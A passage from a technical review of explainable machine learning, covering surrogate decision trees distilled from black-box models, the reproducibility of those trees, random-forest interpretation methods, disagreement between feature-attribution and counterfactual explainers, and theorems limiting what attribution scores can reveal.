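| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The promoter row is odd because the tree was right about the DNA more often than it agreed with the network. The three percentages imply that the tree gave the correct answer on about 60% of the cases the network got wrong, so reading the tree would have explained little about why the network made mistakes.

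In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) also generated inputs where the tree needed them, but drew them from a statistical model fitted to the training data. Their trees had higher fidelity than ordinary ones on all twelve tasks in their main comparison. They also extracted a tree from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk from medical records. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree predicted low risk for anyone with one of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection.

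A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor, who might have helped them lower their risk. Consistent with this, patients in the same group with no previous visits had a higher risk than patients with one. The effect was present in the forest as well as in the tree. A ranking of features would have missed it, since none of these diagnoses was among the forest's top 40.

Bastani and colleagues also compared their tree with a rule list extracted from the same forest by asking 46 graduate students to answer questions using each. For the rule list, 65% correctly answered a question that depended on noticing that only the first three lines applied to certain patients, compared with 91% for the equivalent question about the tree. The researchers could check four questions against the forest. The tree gave the right answer to all four and the rule list to three, so a reader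 could understand the rule list perfectly and still be wrong about the forest.

For images, a split on a single pixel is not much use. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, therefore gave each node a learned filter **w** covering the whole image. An input **x** goes right with probability

*p*(**x**) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**x**·**w** + *b*)))

where *b* is a learned constant. The explanation of a prediction is the series of filters along the most probable path. Averaging over all the paths was slightly more accurate, but the explanation would then have involved every filter in the tree.

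On handwritten digits, a soft tree trained on the true labels reached 94.45% accuracy. Training it on a blend of those labels and a neural network's probabilities raised its accuracy to 96.76%, while the network reached 99.21%. On a letter-recognition task, the distilled tree reached 81.0% and the networks 95.9%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 14.9% of cases. Frosst and Hinton propose using the tree in place of the network, at some loss of accuracy, and acknowledge that the tree "works in a completely different way". If someone keeps the network and uses the tree to explain it, the gap becomes a loss of fidelity, because the tree does not always predict what the network predicts.

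### A student beside a model of real outcomes

Sometimes the analyst cannot run the model at all. COMPAS, the rearrest tool, is proprietary, but the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores and criminal records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, trained two additive models on this data. The mimic model predicts the COMPAS score, and the outcome model predicts whether the person reoffended. Both have the form

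*h*₀ + Σ *h*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *h*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

where each *h*ᵢ is a curve for one feature and each *h*ᵢⱼ covers a pair. Because the contributions add up, an analyst can subtract one model's age curve from the other's and see where the scores depart from the outcomes. There is no obvious way to do this with two trees.

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on scores whose workings were at least partly known. One was a simple rule for estimating whether someone stopped by the New York police had a weapon, which gave 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point for each of two others. The mimic recovered all three point values and gave every other feature zero. For a Chicago police score, they supplied 16 features, eight of which the police say they use, and the mimic's curves were flat for the other eight.

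For COMPAS, the mimic and outcome models showed very similar effects for prior offences. They differed for 18- and 19-year-olds, whom the mimic model rated as low risk although their actual risk appeared to be the highest. The mimic model also assigned higher risk to African Americans, and lower risk to white defendants, than the outcome model did. Tan and colleagues add that the outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination.

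These findings are less certain than the ones from New York and Chicago. On COMPAS's ten-point scale, the mimic's typical error was about two points, and a random forest did no better. A statistical test also suggested that the data lacked features COMPAS uses. Race could be a proxy for some of them, a concern similar to Rudin's objection to surrogates.

Tan and colleagues included race to find out whether the scores vary with it, even if COMPAS never receives it as an input. The race curve therefore can't show that COMPAS uses race.

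### Why high fidelity leaves several explanations standing

Fidelity measures only how closely a surrogate's outputs match the model's, and even high fidelity can allow considerable disagreement between them. Yet Bastani and colleagues argue that a good enough surrogate "mirrors the computation performed by the complex model", and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) treats high fidelity as the sign of a trustworthy local explanation.

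Suppose two students each match a yes/no model on 95% of cases. Whenever the students differ from each other, exactly one of them differs from the model, so

share of cases where *A* and *B* differ ≤ (1 − fidelity(*A*)) + (1 − fidelity(*B*))

Two equally good students can give opposite answers for up to 10% of applicants here, or 2,000 of the bank's 20,000. A high fidelity score can also be nearly uninformative. If the bank approves 95% of applicants, a student that approves everyone has a fidelity of 95%.

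Students with identical outputs can use different features. Suppose the bank's applicants with a missed payment are exactly the ones with a low credit rating. One student can then split on missed payments and another on the rating, and no test on those applicants will distinguish them. A rejected applicant would get different advice depending on which student it was based on. Someone who wants the model to look fair could report the student that makes it look fairer.

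Two distilled trees can match a model on every possible input and still give different reasons for the same decision. For example, the lending model approves anyone with a high salary or a guarantor, and two trees with two splits each can reproduce this rule exactly. The tree that splits on salary first approves an applicant who has both without checking for a guarantor, while the tree that splits on the guarantor first approves the same applicant without checking their salary.

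*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer that any random forest can be converted into a single tree of minimal size with exactly the same outputs. The smallest such tree may still be too large to read, and several trees can tie for smallest, as with the lending model.

In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 methods on 11 simulations and 67 benchmark datasets. They measured separately how closely each method matched the forest's predictions and how closely it matched the forest's use of features, and no method was best at everything. In one simulation, only two of the twenty features affected the outcome. RuleFit matched the forest's predictions best but relied on a different mix of features. Selecting the forest's most typical tree gave the closest match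 on features, but that tree also used most of the irrelevant ones. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether the aim is to explain the forest, which does split on those features, or the outcome, which they don't affect.

For numerical outcomes, SLIM, a tree with a small additive model in each leaf, usually matched the forest's predictions most closely, ranking first on 23 of 28 benchmark datasets. Mairhöfer and colleagues did not tune the methods' settings, so the rankings could change with tuning. They also did not test stability. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) had found that SLIM was often less stable than two of its competitors.

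### How many queries a stable tree needs

Distilling the same model twice with fresh random inputs can produce different trees. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, distilled one random forest 100 times for each of eight datasets. When they used nine times as many artificial inputs as training cases, all 100 trees were different for each of five datasets.

The trouble starts when two candidate splits are almost equally good. Chance decides between them, and everything further down the tree then changes. Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to keep running the forest on new inputs until the winning split would probably win again. Let Δ be the gap between the two best splits, and let *s*²/*n* be the variance of the estimated gap after *n* queries. The winner is safe enough when

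*n* > 2*z*²*s*² / Δ²

where *z* is about 1.28 if the analyst accepts a 10% risk of a different choice. Halving the gap quadruples the number of queries.

On simulated data with only five features, it took a limit of a million queries per split before all 100 runs gave the same five-layer tree. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of cases whether the limit was ten thousand or a million, so fidelity gave no hint of the instability. On the real datasets, Zhou and colleagues allowed up to 500,000 queries per split. Five of the eight show the range:

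| Dataset | Different trees in 100 runs, fixed queries | Different trees, up to 500,000 per split | Runs giving the commonest tree, up to 500,000 per split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Climate simulations | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 100 | 9 | 68 |
| White wine quality | 100 | 25 | 30 |
| Car evaluation | 70 | 41 | 13 |

A full six-layer tree has 31 splits, so even if each has a 95% chance of recurring, the whole tree will recur only about one time in five.

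*A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) extends this kind of test to other types of student model. But a reproducible tree may not be the only good one. If it takes half a million queries to determine which of two splits is better, the rejected split would have described the forest almost equally well, but the reader never sees it. The result also depends on the input distribution the analyst chooses, even though Bastani and colleagues prove that their trees stabilize as the number of samples grows. Zhou and colleagues kept the forest fixed and did not test whether retraining it on new data would change the tree.

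### Methods made for random forests

Haddouchi and Berrado (2024), in *A survey and taxonomy of methods interpreting random forest models*, classify 59 methods published up to 2021. Almost 40% extract rules and about 30% score or plot features. The rest include methods that shrink the forest, group similar cases or provide interactive displays. Four common approaches answer rather different questions:

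| Method | What it reports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | How much each feature's splits helped to sort the training cases | Favours features with many possible split points |
| Permutation importance | How much accuracy falls when a feature's values are shuffled | Misleading when features are correlated |
| Rule extraction | A short list of if-then rules taken from the trees | The rules may not reproduce the forest's predictions |
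| Tree-specific Shapley values | Each feature's share of a single prediction | Depends on how absent features are handled |

Impurity importance takes almost no computation beyond training the forest. The Gini impurity of a group of cases is 1 − Σ*p*ₖ², where *p*ₖ is the share of cases in class *k*. It is 0.5 for an even mix of yes and no, and 0 when all the cases are in the same class. The drop in impurity at a split is the parent group's impurity minus the weighted average impurity of the two new groups. A feature's importance is the sum of the drops at all the splits that use it, across all the trees in the forest.

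The bias arises because, as Mairhöfer and colleagues explain, a feature with more possible split points has more chances to produce a large drop. A group of four training cases, two yes and two no, is enough to show it. Suppose that two features are both pure noise:

- **A yes/no feature that puts two cases on each side.** One time in three it happens to separate the classes perfectly, for a drop of 0.5. Otherwise the drop is 0. The average is 0.167.
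- **A feature with four distinct values.** The algorithm can cut in three places and keep the best. One time in three it also separates the classes perfectly, but otherwise it can still split off a single case, for a drop of 0.167. The average is 0.278.

The second feature receives two-thirds more credit, although neither carries any information. In a lending forest, the same effect would favour salary over a yes/no feature such as having a guarantor. Some tree algorithms reduce this bias by using a statistical test to choose the feature before looking for the split point.

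Permutation importance avoids most of this problem by using cases that a tree did not see in training. Shuffling a noise feature does not worsen predictions for those cases on average, because whatever the tree learnt from it was an accident of the training data. Correlated features cause a different problem. If the data give salary in both pounds and euros, shuffling one column leaves the other intact, so salary can look less important than it is. Haddouchi and Berrado list two revised versions of the method from 2020, intended to make the scores more stable and easier to interpret.

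Rule extraction shows the conditions behind a forest's predictions, which importance scores omit. The inTrees method, for example, turns every path through the forest into a rule, removes unnecessary conditions and builds an ordered list from the most accurate rules. In Mairhöfer and colleagues' comparison, it had the best average rank for matching forests' predictions on the classification benchmarks. But inTrees measures the accuracy of its rules against the recorded outcomes rather than the forest's predictions, so the list can predict well where the forest does not.

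Shapley values take a lot of computation for most models, but an algorithm called TreeSHAP calculates them efficiently for trees by using the fact that each tree has a limited number of leaves. Averaging their absolute values over many cases gives a ranking of features for the whole forest. The analyst still has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent.

Some analysts combine distillation with TreeSHAP. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) had no access to COMPAS, so it trained a tree ensemble to predict which defendants received a low risk score, and then calculated Shapley values for the ensemble. Given one defendant with a low score and one without, the ensemble ranked them correctly about 83% of the time. The Shapley values describe the ensemble, including where it differs from COMPAS.

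## How often explanation methods disagree and how practitioners choose

Hand-worked examples show that two explainers can conflict, but not how often they do on real models. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 84% said they regularly met conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The interviewees described conflicts in which two explanations put different features at the top, ranked the same features in a different order, or gave the same feature opposite signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into six measures of disagreement and applied them to six explainers.

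### Measuring disagreement

Most of the measures use only the top *k* features of each explanation, meaning the *k* features with the largest scores regardless of sign. The four main ones are:

- **Feature agreement:** the share of the top *k* features that appear in both lists.
- **Rank agreement:** the share that appear in both lists at the same position.
- **Sign agreement:** the share that appear in both lists with the same sign.
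- **Rank correlation:** Spearman's coefficient, 1 − 6Σ*d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d*ᵢ is the difference between feature *i*'s two ranks and *n* is the number of features compared. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The other two measures are signed rank agreement, which requires a feature to have the same position and the same sign in both explanations, and pairwise rank agreement, which is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

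Suppose two explainers score the four features behind one loan decision, with negative scores counting against the applicant:

| Rank | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed payments, −0.40 | Salary, −0.30 |
| 2 | Salary, +0.25 | Missed payments, −0.20 |
| 3 | Debts, −0.10 | Age, −0.15 |
| 4 | Age, −0.05 | Debts, −0.05 |

The two top-three lists share missed payments and salary, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only missed payments has the same sign in both, so sign agreement is 1/3. Neither shared feature is in the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 0. Yet the rank correlation over all four features is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6, because each feature's rank differs by only one place.

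Krishna and colleagues count a disagreement as non-trivial if an agreement score is below 0.75 or a rank correlation is below 0.5. By that standard, these two explanations disagree on features, signs and ranks, but their rank correlation is not low enough to count as a disagreement.

Two methods can also get a high agreement score simply because the dataset has few features. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features in their version of the COMPAS rearrest data, which has only seven. Any two lists of five must share at least three features, and two random lists would share 71% of their features on average.

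### Tables, text and images

Of the six models, four were for tabular data (a logistic regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a small neural network), one was for news text (an LSTM, an older type of language network) and one was for images (ResNet-18). The explanation methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. The gradient methods do not work on tree models, so those had only LIME and KernelSHAP explanations. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, so resampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement.

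| Data | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, neural network | Rank correlation, all 15 pairs of explainers | Negative for several defendants or more in 14 of the 15 pairs |
| News text | Rank agreement on the top 11 words | Below 0.1 for most pairs |
| News text | Feature agreement, gradient and gradient × input | 0.61 |
| Images, by segment | Rank correlation, LIME and KernelSHAP | 0.90 |
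| Images, by pixel | Rank correlation, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad | 0.001 |

On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but there was much less agreement between the two pairs. This is expected from the formulas, because gradient × input and integrated gradients measure contributions rather than sensitivity.

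A score just under 0.1 would be well above chance, even though the text result looks worst. Matching exact positions is a strict test for a list of eleven words. Those words were about a quarter of a typical text, so two random rankings would put the same word in the same position only about 2% of the time. The score is still no use to someone who wants to know which word mattered most.

The image results are harder to interpret. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may depend on whether the features are segments or pixels. But they used different explainers for segments and pixels, and LIME and KernelSHAP may agree partly because their designs are similar.

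Disagreement for the neural network was similar to or stronger than disagreement for logistic regression. It did not change drastically when Krishna and colleagues added datasets with up to 128 features.

These are all small models by 2026 standards, and so are those in an earlier study of text, *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021). The study compared LIME, integrated gradients, the related method DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two explanations put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.27, meaning two explainers agreed on the order of about 63% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

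The average correlation was 0.43 for an LSTM and only 0.11 for DistilBERT, a compact transformer that is more similar to today's language models. For film reviews, the correlation between LIME and integrated gradients fell from 0.65 on the LSTM to about 0.1 on DistilBERT. Ranking every word probably overstates the disagreement, because a few words may determine a review's verdict, and the order of the rest hardly matters.

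More recent evidence from a different kind of test supports the same conclusion. In Schlegel and Hänsch's 2026 flood-mapping experiment, changing only how they filled the hidden patches reversed the signs. Explanations also change when the analyst keeps SHAP but replaces the model, which *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studies.

### When every answer is correct

Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would reverse the decision, disagree in another way, because two different explanations can both be true. Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns at least £30,000 or owes at most £5,000, and rejects an applicant who earns £26,000 and owes £7,000. One method might report that the applicant would have been approved if they had earned £4,000 more, and another that they would have been approved if they had repaid £2,000. The lender can confirm both by running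 the model with each change.

In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) ran ten counterfactual methods, SHAP and a method for finding if-then rules on two black-box models and 40 datasets. They describe the level of disagreement among the more than 192,000 resulting explanations as alarmingly high. The type of algorithm and the characteristics of the dataset seemed to account for most of the disagreement.

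The methods differ because their designers had different goals for a counterfactual. Some minimise the total change, others minimise the number of features changed, and others try to keep the altered case realistic, to avoid advice such as telling an applicant to wait 200 years. Brughmans and colleagues point out that a counterfactual can be correct in this sense and still be useless. A variety of counterfactuals can therefore help an applicant who cannot get a pay rise but could repay a debt. It also lets whoever chooses the explanation leave out a particular feature.

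### How practitioners resolve a conflict

Krishna and colleagues ran an online study to find out what people do when explanations conflict. It had 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, and 12 of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of bar charts explaining the COMPAS neural network's predictions. The researchers had picked pairs that strongly disagreed, and participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases.

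When participants saw any disagreement, they could choose one of the two explanations or answer "it depends". They answered "it depends" 38% of the time. KernelSHAP was the clear favourite: participants picked it in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared, compared with 7.0% for gradient × input. Their reasons fell mainly into three groups:

- **The method's reputation (33%).** Participants cited its theory, its stability or simply a more recent paper.
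- **Intuition (32%).** One explanation was closer to what they expected to matter.
- **The type of data (23%).** They regarded LIME and SHAP as the methods for tabular data.

Academics relied on intuition more often than people from industry did (40% against 26%), while people from industry cited theory more often. Relying on intuition is risky when using an explanation to find a model's faults. For example, an analyst would not expect a newsgroup classifier to depend on the word "Posting", so they might reject the explanation that revealed it.

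Participants had only the charts, so they could not test either explanation against the network. Krishna and colleagues therefore also asked participants about their everyday work. Of the 19 practitioners who answered, 14 had encountered disagreements between explanation methods, and three of the other five said they had not really paid attention. Of those 14, seven relied on a favourite method or a rule of thumb, five were unsure or had no way to resolve the disagreement, and two used a measure such as fidelity. One participant wrote that data scientists resolve disagreements by "picking their favorite algorithm".

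Krishna and colleagues combine the first two groups and report that 86% (12 of 14 people) used ad hoc rules or did not know what to do. The sample is too small for a reliable estimate of how common this is, but the result fits the more recent survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, in which many respondents did not know how to check an explanation.

A few of the "it depends" answers were more careful. One participant recognized that the two charts showed different things, and said the choice depended on whether they wanted to compare the defendant with a baseline person or understand how the model behaved in cases close to that defendant's.

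### Real disagreements and mismatched settings

Sarpong and Commey turn this observation into a procedure for investigating a conflict between two feature-scoring methods:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output of the model and use the same features. One might explain a probability and the other a raw score, or one might score words and the other parts of words.
2. Compare their baselines and how they treat absent features.
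3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it again with many more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods match on all these points.

*GRANITE* (2026) similarly limits its definition of the disagreement problem. It excludes comparisons between local and global explanations, or between scores for single features and scores for groups, because these describe different things. It includes disagreement caused by how the methods replace missing features or handle combined effects. *GRANITE* then searches for regions of the data where the explanations agree.

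Many of the conflicts that Krishna and colleagues measured would fail at the second step. They dealt with sampling error, but they compared plain gradients, which use no baseline, with KernelSHAP, which uses one. Sarpong and Commey say it would be strange if the methods in comparisons like this one agreed.

Two explanation methods can disagree even when they explain the same words against the same baseline. Neely and colleagues compared integrated gradients and DeepLIFT this way, using a padding token that stands for no word as the baseline. On DistilBERT, the correlation between the two methods was only between 0.05 and 0.22 across the five datasets, while on the LSTM it reached 0.87 for one of the same datasets. Unless approximation error explains the low correlations, they reflect a difference between the methods themselves.

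The procedure is useful because it stops an analyst from calling a method wrong when only its baseline differs, but the conflict can still cause harm. If one explainer lists salary as the main reason for a rejection and another lists missed payments, the rejected applicant still needs to know which to act on, and is unlikely to know that the two explainers used different baselines.

*XALIGN* (2026) argues that disagreement between explanations should be treated as a source of insight into the model, and criticises existing tools for not supporting joint analysis of rules and feature scores from the same model. For example, a large gap between conditional and interventional Shapley values indicates that the features are statistically dependent, but to interpret the gap this way, the analyst must know which setting caused it.

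### Matching a question to a technique

If many conflicts come from methods that answer different questions, the user has to know which method answers theirs. Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that users often can't be expected to know this. They describe a user's uncertainty as

ω = (*x*, *y*, φ)

where *x* is the input, *y* is the model's output and φ is what the user doesn't understand, including why they want to know. Let *E*\*(ω) be the set of techniques that would resolve this uncertainty. If the user picks technique *ê*, the selection problem occurs when

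*ê* ∉ *E*\*(ω)

Two people looking at the same rejected loan application may need different techniques. The applicant wants to know what to change, which calls for a counterfactual explanation, while a trainee who wants to learn about lending may need an explanation of the whole model. Both would ask their question in ordinary language, but they usually have to pick a technique in the software. A developer who chooses the technique for them in advance has to guess what they will ask.

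This argument is convincing that users can choose the wrong technique, but because it rests on premises rather than measurements, it cannot show how often they do. Vlases and Morrison call for studies to find out. Krishna and colleagues' results support the argument indirectly, because if experienced data scientists fall back on favourite techniques, other users are unlikely to do better.

Vlases and Morrison propose having a language model read the user's question and pass it to a suitable explanation technique. They outline a version for medical images, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash would direct questions to four techniques, and suggest comparing it with an interface that simply lists the techniques.

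*Explanation Navigator* (2026) is used later, when the user is already looking at an explanation. It combines a language model with a record of what each method is for and which conclusions it cannot support. Such a system could have warned Jane's stakeholders at the bank that SHAP values would not answer their question about salary. Separate explanation tools calculate the values, so the language model does not have to make them up.

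Both designs could prevent the crudest mismatches, but neither choosing the right technique nor knowing its limits determines which baseline to use. A system that correctly chooses SHAP for a question could still give either of two rankings, depending on a baseline the user never sees.

### Combining explainers

Some analysts prefer to run several explainers and report what they have in common, most simply by averaging the scores. For the model *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ at the input (2, 3), the gradient scores are 3 and 2, because a small increase in *x*₁ would raise the output more than the same increase in *x*₂. Shapley values with a baseline of (1, 1) are 2 and 3, because *x*₂ accounts for more of the rise from the baseline. Both sets of scores are correct, but averaging them gives 2.5 for each input, a tie that is wrong both for the effect of a small increase and for the rise from the baseline.

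Another problem with voting is that explainers are not independent. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad usually agree, so in a vote of three they would tend to outvote KernelSHAP, whichever was more accurate. Giving more weight to explainers whose scores barely change when the input changes slightly is an alternative, but it can favor a useless explainer. One that always gave the same scores, with salary ranked first, whatever the model or the applicant, would be perfectly stable and get the most weight.

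Agreement between methods also does not prove that an explanation is right. LIME and KernelSHAP could agree completely on which patches led a classifier to label a sepia photograph "retro", and both would miss the sepia tone.

Neely and colleagues argue against using agreement between explanation methods as a test of quality in general. Several researchers had argued that a new method was good because its rankings correlated with those of established methods. This assumes that the established rankings are close to ideal. But a ranking captures so little of a model's behaviour that many different rankings may be equally faithful. Without a known correct ranking, a correlation only measures how similar two rankings are.

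Pooling works better for counterfactuals, provided that the analyst selects from the pool instead of averaging it. For the applicant who earns £26,000 and owes £7,000, averaging the two correct answers gives a £2,000 rise and a £1,000 repayment, and the lender would still reject that application. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024) collected candidates from nine methods on four datasets and chose among them using several criteria. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that the chosen counterfactuals were competitive with those of the best single methods. Someone still has to decide how much each criterion matters, but running the model shows whether a candidate reverses the decision, and feature scores have no equally direct check.

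Another approach is to train the model itself so that explainers agree about it. *Can PEAR Make Deep Learning Easier to Trust?* describes the resulting gains in consensus as modest. Larger gains would not necessarily mean better explanations, because a training penalty for disagreement is just as low when two explainers make the same mistake as when both are right.

Training can also make explanation methods agree by making the model simpler. For a linear model with a baseline of zero, gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give each feature the same score, its weight times its value. Training a network to be more linear would therefore make these methods' scores more similar, and the scores could be accurate for the new network. But the organisation would have replaced the model it selected, perhaps with a less accurate one, and would know no more about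 why the original model made its predictions.

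## Why no explanation method is best for every question

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, by Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, shows that eight common explainers with very different designs can all be written as searches for the simple model that best approximates the black box near an input. They differ in how they define "near" and in how they measure the quality of the approximation. This shared form makes it possible to state precisely why none of them is always best, and it suggests a rule for excluding some.

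### Eight explainers as one problem

Let *f* be the black box, *x*₀ the input, and *G* a class of simple models, here the linear ones. A random change ξ, drawn from a distribution *Z*, turns *x*₀ into an altered input. *Z* therefore defines the neighbourhood. The explanation is

*g*\* = the *g* in *G* that minimises E[ ℓ(*f*, *g*, *x*₀, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from *Z*

The loss ℓ measures how much the two models' outputs differ on an altered input. Its average must be zero if and only if the models agree throughout the neighbourhood.

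| Explainer | Altered inputs | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME (LIME with continuous noise) | Input plus random noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus random noise | Slopes |
| Gradient | Input plus noise that shrinks to nothing | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | Input multiplied by a random factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | Input multiplied by a factor close to 1 | Slopes |
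| LIME | Random features set to zero, closer copies weighted more | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to zero | Change in output |

The table helps explain why two pairs of gradient methods agreed strongly in Krishna and colleagues' tests. In each pair, one method is a limiting case of the other.

Some methods do not fit the framework. DeepLIFT, for example, can give different scores for two networks that produce the same output for every input. Its scores depend on how the network is implemented, so it cannot be approximating only the function the network computes.

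### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose *f* is too complicated for any model in *G* to reproduce. Define

*d*(*f*, *G*) = the minimum, over all *g* in *G*, of the largest loss of *g* on any input

Each simple model in *G* has a largest loss when it approximates *f*, and *d*(*f*, *G*) is the smallest of these largest losses. By the theorem, however well an explanation *g*\* fits *f* in one neighbourhood of *x*₀, there is another neighbourhood of *x*₀ in which its largest loss is at least *d*(*f*, *G*).

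To prove this, we let the new neighbourhood be the straight line from *x*₀ to the input where *g*\* has its largest loss. The largest loss of *g*\* on the line is then its largest loss anywhere, and by definition no simple model has a largest loss below *d*(*f*, *G*).

The cubic model *f*(*x*) = *x*³ − 3*x*, explained at 0, illustrates the theorem. The inputs range from −3 to 3, and the loss is the gap between the curve and the line.

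| Line through 0 | Largest gap between −1 and 1 | Largest gap between −3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope −2.4 (least squares, −1 to 1) | 0.4 | 25.2 |
| Slope 2.4 (least squares, −3 to 3) | 4.4 | 10.8 |
| Slope 3.75 (smallest worst gap, −3 to 3) | 5.75 | 6.75 |

No line can do better than 6.75 over the whole range, so *d* is 6.75 here. The line that achieves this is the worst of the three near zero. The last two rows use the same neighbourhood and differ only in the loss, which changes the slope from 2.4 to 3.75.

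The theorem is weaker than its name may suggest, because it guarantees only that a bad neighbourhood exists, and that neighbourhood may include inputs nobody cares about. Some explainers can still be better than others for a given purpose. Once someone has fixed the neighbourhood, the loss and the class of simple models, the best explanation is whichever one minimises the loss. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood is futile.

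### Model recovery as a rule for choosing

If *f* is in *G*, then *d*(*f*, *G*) is zero and the theorem places no limit on the explainer. Han and colleagues base their rule for choosing an explainer on this case. When the black box is a simple model, the explainer should return that model under at least one setting of its noise. They call this model recovery and describe it as a sanity check.

The investment model 1.05*x*₁ + 10*x*₂ is linear, so an explainer that passes should return 1.05 and 10. The gradient does. Gradient × input returns the weights multiplied by the input, which came to 1,050 and 500 for the saver with two investments. With a baseline of zero, so do integrated gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. The result depends on the type of feature:

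| Type of feature | Example | Explainers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Salary | Gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME |
| Yes or no | Has a guarantor | LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion |
| Several separate values | Number of missed payments | None of the eight |

Leaving out the final multiplication by the input repairs gradient × input and integrated gradients. A similar change does not fully repair LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion for continuous features, because these methods use only two values of each feature, its original value and zero. Suppose the simple models are sine waves and the black box is sin(π*x*), explained at *x* = 1. The black box outputs zero at both 1 and 0, so these methods cannot distinguish it from a model that always outputs zero.

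Han and colleagues tested the framework on World Health Organization data about life expectancy and on 9,871 applications for home-equity credit. For each dataset they trained one linear or logistic model and three small neural networks, and they explained 100 test cases. They did three experiments:

- **Do the rewritten methods match the originals?** Seven explainers from Captum, Meta's explanation software, gave very similar scores to their versions in the framework.
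- **Which methods recover a linear model?** On the life-expectancy data, gradients and SmoothGrad returned the model's weights. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input returned the weights multiplied by the input.
- **Does the best method depend on the neighbourhood?** The researchers altered the features that each method had ranked lowest, which should barely affect the prediction. When they set those features to zero, the five methods that multiply by the input did best. When they added random noise instead, gradients and SmoothGrad did best.

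The networks had three, five or eight hidden layers, with only eight nodes in each. On the credit data, all three reached 75% accuracy, barely more than logistic regression's 74%. The experiments confirm the algebra, but networks this small show little about how the methods compare on a large one.

The rule excludes some methods, but it doesn't determine which settings to use for a method that passes. SmoothGrad recovers a linear model exactly at any noise level σ, but its slope for the cubic at 0 is 3σ² − 3, which is −2.25 for σ = 0.5 and 9 for σ = 2. Han and colleagues leave the choice of σ to the context.

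The rule also assumes that the user wants the model's weights. A saver who asks which investment will make up most of the final sum needs the amounts, 1,050 and 500, but model recovery would rule out every method that gives them.

### Two models with the same score

The no-free-lunch theorem guarantees that an explanation fails somewhere. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some explainers can fail right beside the input they explain. Their theorem covers any explainer with two properties:

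- **Completeness:** the scores add up to *f*(*x*) minus the model's average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Interventional Shapley values have both properties, and so do integrated gradients for suitably smooth models.

A lending model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose an applicant earns £30,000 and the baseline is a salary of £20,000. Two models give these chances of approval, with straight lines in between:

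| Salary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 (baseline) | 40% | 40% |
| £28,000 | 40% | 60% |
| £30,000 (applicant) | 50% | 50% |
| £32,000 | 60% | 40% |

Completeness requires the score for salary to be 50% − 40%, or +10 points, in both models. A small pay rise would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B, but the score does not show which model the lender has. The score can also change when the model stays the same near the applicant. Raising model A's output at £20,000 to 70%, for example, would change the score to −20 points.

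Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result as a test. A user sees an explainer's scores for one input and must decide between two descriptions of the model nearby, such as "approval rises with salary" and "approval falls with salary". Let specificity be the lowest chance, over all models of the rising kind, that the user correctly answers "rises". Let sensitivity be the lowest chance, over all models of the falling kind, that the user correctly answers "falls". For any complete and linear explainer,

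specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, so the two sides are equal. In this sense, the scores are no better than random guessing.

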